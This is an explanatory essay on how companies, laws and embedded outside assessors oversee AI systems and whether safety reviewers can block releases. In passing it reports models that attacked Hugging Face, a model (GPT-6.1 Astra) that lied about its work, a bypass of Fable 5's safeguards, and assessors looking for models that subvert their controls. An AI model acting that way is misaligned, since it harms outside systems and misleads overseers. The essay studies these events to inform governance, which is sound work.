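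Many of these decisions could go to an AI approval committee. In a hospital, it might include a doctor, a nurse, a lawyer, a security specialist and the data protection officer. If no department may buy an AI system without the committee's approval, the committee holds required sign-off, the third rung of the ladder. A department head who disagrees has to appeal to the hospital's chief executive.

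The committee still needs good information. The healthcare studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed all found that privacy and compliance rules made it hard for developers to share internal data with clinicians. Doctors and pharmacists also had little time for repeated evaluations. A doctor on the committee may therefore have to judge a diagnostic tool from the supplier's summary, like the bank validator who can't run the model herself.

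A committee's refusal rate is hard to interpret, partly because staff can use AI without asking. The hospital's committee might receive 50 requests in a year and refuse five, a rate of 10%, while 200 of the hospital's 2,000 employees paste patients' details into a free chatbot to draft letters. The committee would never have reviewed this use, which may be riskier than anything it refused.

Refusals and delays can increase unapproved use. If the committee takes eight weeks to consider a letter-writing tool and then refuses it, some staff will keep using the free one on their own phones. The hospital has no contract with that tool's supplier and no record of what staff typed into it, and blocking the website on hospital computers won't block it on the phones. An approved tool that does the same job safely would probably prevent more unapproved use than another warning. The committee could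 also decide simple requests within a few days and save its time for systems that affect treatment.

A committee can miss even official systems if nobody has listed them. The technology companies in *Minimum Viable Ethics* often had poor or missing records of their AI models, and ethics staff had to survey engineers to find out what existed. Sometimes the original developers had left and nobody fully understood how a model worked. The Federal Reserve describes a full inventory of models as common practice at banks, so a bank's committee probably starts with a better list than a hospital's does.

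Some organisations give the new AI duties to their data protection officer. This makes sense when the main risk is to personal data, because the officer already reviews such risks. But the officer's legal protection covers data protection work. If a hospital's officer objects to a diagnostic tool because it misses tumours, the hospital could argue that the protection doesn't apply because the objection is unrelated to that work.

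Letting her approve AI systems could also create the kind of conflict of interest the EU's Court of Justice has warned about. It would be safer for her to advise the committee without voting.

### AI that arrives in a software update

A right to refuse purchases doesn't cover AI that arrives without a purchase. Suppose the hospital signed a five-year contract in 2023 for a patient record system that then contained no AI. In 2026 the supplier sends a routine update that adds a tool for summarising a patient's history. The hospital pays nothing extra and signs no new contract, so the purchasing department doesn't notify the committee, and the tool appears on doctors' screens the next morning.

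If the tool leaves out an important allergy in one of every 2,000 summaries, and doctors request 1,000 summaries a day, the hospital will have a dangerous omission every two days on average. A committee that learns of this can ask the supplier to switch the tool off. If the supplier refuses, the hospital's only other option may be to cancel the whole contract and move millions of records to another system. Refusing the tool before the purchase would have cost almost nothing, but the finance director may now think that refusing it would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

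In its guidance, the Federal Reserve expects banks to understand the models they buy and to keep monitoring their performance, even when the supplier won't reveal the code or data. It also suggests further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use. But a bank can only monitor a feature it knows about, and the guidance would not cover a summarising tool built on generative AI.

The hospital could deal with most of this in the original contract. It would require the supplier to give 60 days' notice of any new AI feature, deliver it switched off, and let the hospital keep using the rest of the system without it. The hospital's IT department, which installs the updates, would send each notice to the committee, and nobody would switch the feature on until the committee had tested it on the hospital's own records. A large hospital group could probably insist on such terms. A small clinic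 that is one of a supplier's 3,000 customers might have to accept the standard contract, and its committee could then refuse only products the clinic hadn't already bought.

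## Whether laws and outside assessors strengthen internal AI oversight

Customers can bargain with an AI developer over contract terms, but only governments can order it to change how it makes decisions. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers. The European Union has a code of practice for them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors into their offices. These measures may help safety reviewers by making some overrides of their decisions illegal or by bringing overrides to outsiders' attention, though none gives reviewers a veto.

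### What the laws require inside a company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, how it reviews safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, and what internal governance ensures that staff follow these processes. The company chooses that governance, so it can let the chief executive overrule every reviewer.

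Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company in this group earns more than that in a day. But the duty to follow the framework helps reviewers whose company has written a strict one. If the framework prohibits releasing a model before the safety team finishes its tests, an executive who skips the tests breaks state law as well as a company rule.

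New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California allows 15 days for most incidents. A 72-hour deadline gives a company a reason to let someone on its safety staff decide quickly what counts as an incident. The deadline helps less when nobody has noticed the incident. OpenAI, for example, took a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

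Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who compared safety reviewers' recommendations with the company's decisions could find cases where the company overrode its reviewers and no visible harm followed. Nearly all the public evidence leaves out such cases.

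However, a company with lax rules could pass an audit every year if the auditor checks only whether it followed those rules. OpenAI proposed similar federal audits in June 2026. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) objects that the auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified.

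The EU goes furthest into a company's internal organisation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, although the Act still applies to it. The Code's safety chapter covers several of the five tests for a team with a mandate to say no:

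- Responsibility. The company must make clear who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who monitors them and who checks that the whole process works, from the board downwards.
- Resources. These people must get enough staff, money, information and computing power.
- Risk culture. Staff should be able to challenge decisions, and the people who assess risks should have enough independence and no incentive to play them down.

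The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion would gain €100 million by releasing a model a month early. Its maximum fine would be €600 million, so a 20% chance of paying it would outweigh the gain. California's $1 million fine would not deter this company even if it were certain. But the Commission would have to show that the company broke the Act, and it is hard to prove that a safety team had too little computing power.

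A company can also assign responsibility to people with little authority. OpenAI's published framework for these laws makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for overseeing risks for EU purposes. A parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, so this board would find it hard to delay a model that OpenAI's leaders in San Francisco wanted to release.

### Protection for employees who report a danger

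SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most internal safety reviewers but leaves out many other engineers. The company may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

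Suppose a reviewer reports that a model could help people make a biological weapon, and the company dismisses her a month later. If she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden makes it harder for the company to justify the dismissal on other grounds, as employers of European data protection officers can usually do despite the officers' legal protection.

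Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever files a report, and normally tell officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. A reviewer therefore has a way to reach the board without going through the executive she objects to.

SB 53 gives employees much weaker protection for reporting ordinary safety problems than for reporting catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A researcher who thinks a model lies too often about its work, as OpenAI's researchers found with GPT-6.1 Astra, might struggle to show a danger on that scale. The law also doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

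Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected European employees who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool for them in November 2025.

There is little evidence yet of how often people use these rights. California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals of employees' reports every year from 2027. A low total could mean either that there were few dangers or that employees were afraid to report them. Boeing's authorized representatives had direct access to the aviation regulator, but at least one who had serious concerns didn't use it.

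### OpenAI's enforceable framework and its voluntary one

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to comply with the Californian and European rules. Critics see it as an example of this problem because they consider it narrower than OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. A comparison of the two texts shows that it is narrower only in some parts.

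| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, and a summary of its framework under the EU Code |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
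| Models | No legal minimum of computing power | Models that the two laws define, mainly after external release |
| If safeguards are inadequate | No release at the High level; development stops at the Critical level | No release |

The enforceable document covers more kinds of danger and, because it uses California's definition, smaller disasters. Some of the wider range of dangers means little in practice, because OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation and most of its levels for loss of control "exploratory".

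The last two rows show the important gap for internal reviewers. Both documents define the top level for cyberattacks in almost the same words, as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. But only the Preparedness Framework requires development to stop at that level. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models before release only "in some cases", when they might get around human oversight. A reviewer who wants to stop a training run therefore has to rely mostly on the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary and which the chief executive can change.

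The Frontier Governance Framework does little to strengthen the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) either. OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, drawing on the group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". The SAG may propose changes to the framework, but the legal department runs the process. Important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. OpenAI must publish these changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

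When it published the newer document, OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The newer document applies the relevant parts to particular legal duties. This is reasonable, since a company that could be fined for breaking any voluntary rule might publish fewer of them. The law still partly covers the voluntary framework, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general might have a case if OpenAI claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, but openly weakening the framework would involve no false statement.

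### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company. He compared them to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that it had begun with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a six-person team with company equipment and desks.

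According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions of certain sensitive material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and explain which of them depended on redacted evidence. This is better than relying on the company's own account, but readers can't check METR's reasoning.

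METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An internal reviewer who had made the same argument would now have outside support. However, the review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July.

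An earlier review seems to have had a more direct effect. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research, and expected the company to publish a revision. The review came close to effective challenge, although it changed a document rather than a model or its use.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but its willingness to contradict Anthropic is evidence against its being too close. The complaint about authority is clearly right, because Anthropic would only be breaking a promise if it shut METR out, whereas a bank that shuts out its supervisors breaks the law.

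OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

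Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

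That last condition could hide the events that would show whether internal reviewers have authority. Suppose a safety engineer tells Apollo that a manager overruled her objection to a training run. If no document supports her account and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, beginning in early December. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

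The most useful term is that the SSC receives Transluce's findings without redactions. Transluce can also bring the committee any disputes about access. The committee can halt a release but has little information of its own. Transluce, which can't halt anything, will see internal tests and transcripts directly, so the two together come closer to a working check than either does alone. METR's work at OpenAI could similarly help with training, because it covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run and METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

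The published terms don't let any assessor stop a release or a training run. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it could also mean that the public learns of an objection to a release only after the model is on sale. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

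### Should the company make the final decision?

Some critics think no amount of advice is enough, because the company still decides. Jackson approved of OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but called it negligent to rely on any private company to judge whether its own model is safe for the public. Companies profit from having the best model, and one that holds back gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI makes a similar point in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, comparing regulators to referees, who can't also play for a team.

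A government veto would also give safety reviewers stronger arguments inside a company. At present, an executive can tell a reviewer that a rival will release a similar model next week, so waiting will protect nobody. If every developer had to pass the same test, the rival would have to wait too. And managers would have a commercial reason to listen when a reviewer warned that a model was likely to fail the test.

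The American government has already used such a power, with almost no procedure. In June 2026 Amazon told officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos, according to Axios. Sexton (2026) notes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or saying what had made the model safe.

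Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but received very different treatment. Anthropic had recently fallen out with the Department of War, so outsiders could reasonably wonder whether officials were judging the model or the company. Officials may have had a good security reason that they couldn't publish. Still, the strongest objection to giving one government the final say is that officials who can take a model offline in 90 minutes could also use that power to punish a critic or protect a favoured company.

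Sexton still wants mandatory vetting. The memo responds that the White House already has an informal veto, and that published criteria and expert tests would make that veto harder to abuse. Licensed private auditors could reduce politicians' influence over the decision, but developers would pay these auditors, who might give approval without real scrutiny.

### A regulator's power and its staff

The proposals for testing models before release differ most on whether anyone can refuse.

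| Proposal in 2026 | Who examines the model | What happens if it looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's federal blueprint (June) | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department | CAISI reports its findings but can't block the release |
| Anthropic's policy framework (June) | Outside assessors | The government can block or reverse the release |
| The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress (July) | Licensed private auditors | They report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and the Commerce Secretary can suspend the model |
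| Sexton (August) | CAISI or licensed auditors | The model can't go on sale |

OpenAI's proposal would require developers to consult the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), just as OpenAI must already consult its own Safety Advisory Group. After a deadline, the developer could release the model even if CAISI hadn't finished. Khan concludes that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity.

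CAISI has a budget of $15 million. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released four models a year and CAISI spent its whole budget on testing them, it would have $750,000 for each model. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year, which would raise that to $5 million.

Suppose CAISI could properly examine 12 of those 20 models. Under OpenAI's deadline, the other eight would go on sale without a finished evaluation, like the heaters whose reviewers hadn't replied in ten days. An internal reviewer might then be worse off, because an executive could say the government hadn't objected. If the models had to wait for approval instead, the queue would grow by eight a year and developers would press the White House for exemptions. A right to refuse is therefore hard to sustain without enough staff.

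Having enough staff wouldn't help assessors much without the right to refuse approval. On the 737 MAX, aviation regulators at least had to overrule their own experts. If CAISI's experts can only publish a report, a company can deploy a model without anyone having to overrule them.

OpenAI's blueprint would also replace state laws with federal ones. Khan warns that Congress could do this quickly, while the methods for measuring dangers such as loss of control might take years to develop. Reviewers could therefore lose the help of SB 53 before the federal system worked.

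Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether release is the right moment to test. She told Axios that any check before release could easily be rushed because companies are eager to launch. She would have assessors examine each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company planned to sell them.

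Regular assessments would also cover models still in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened long before such tests would take place. Apollo stands to benefit from this conclusion, since it offers such assessments, but the dates support it. The assessors would still need somebody with the power to act on a bad result. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model during development, but no one would have to decide before launch whether it was safe to release.
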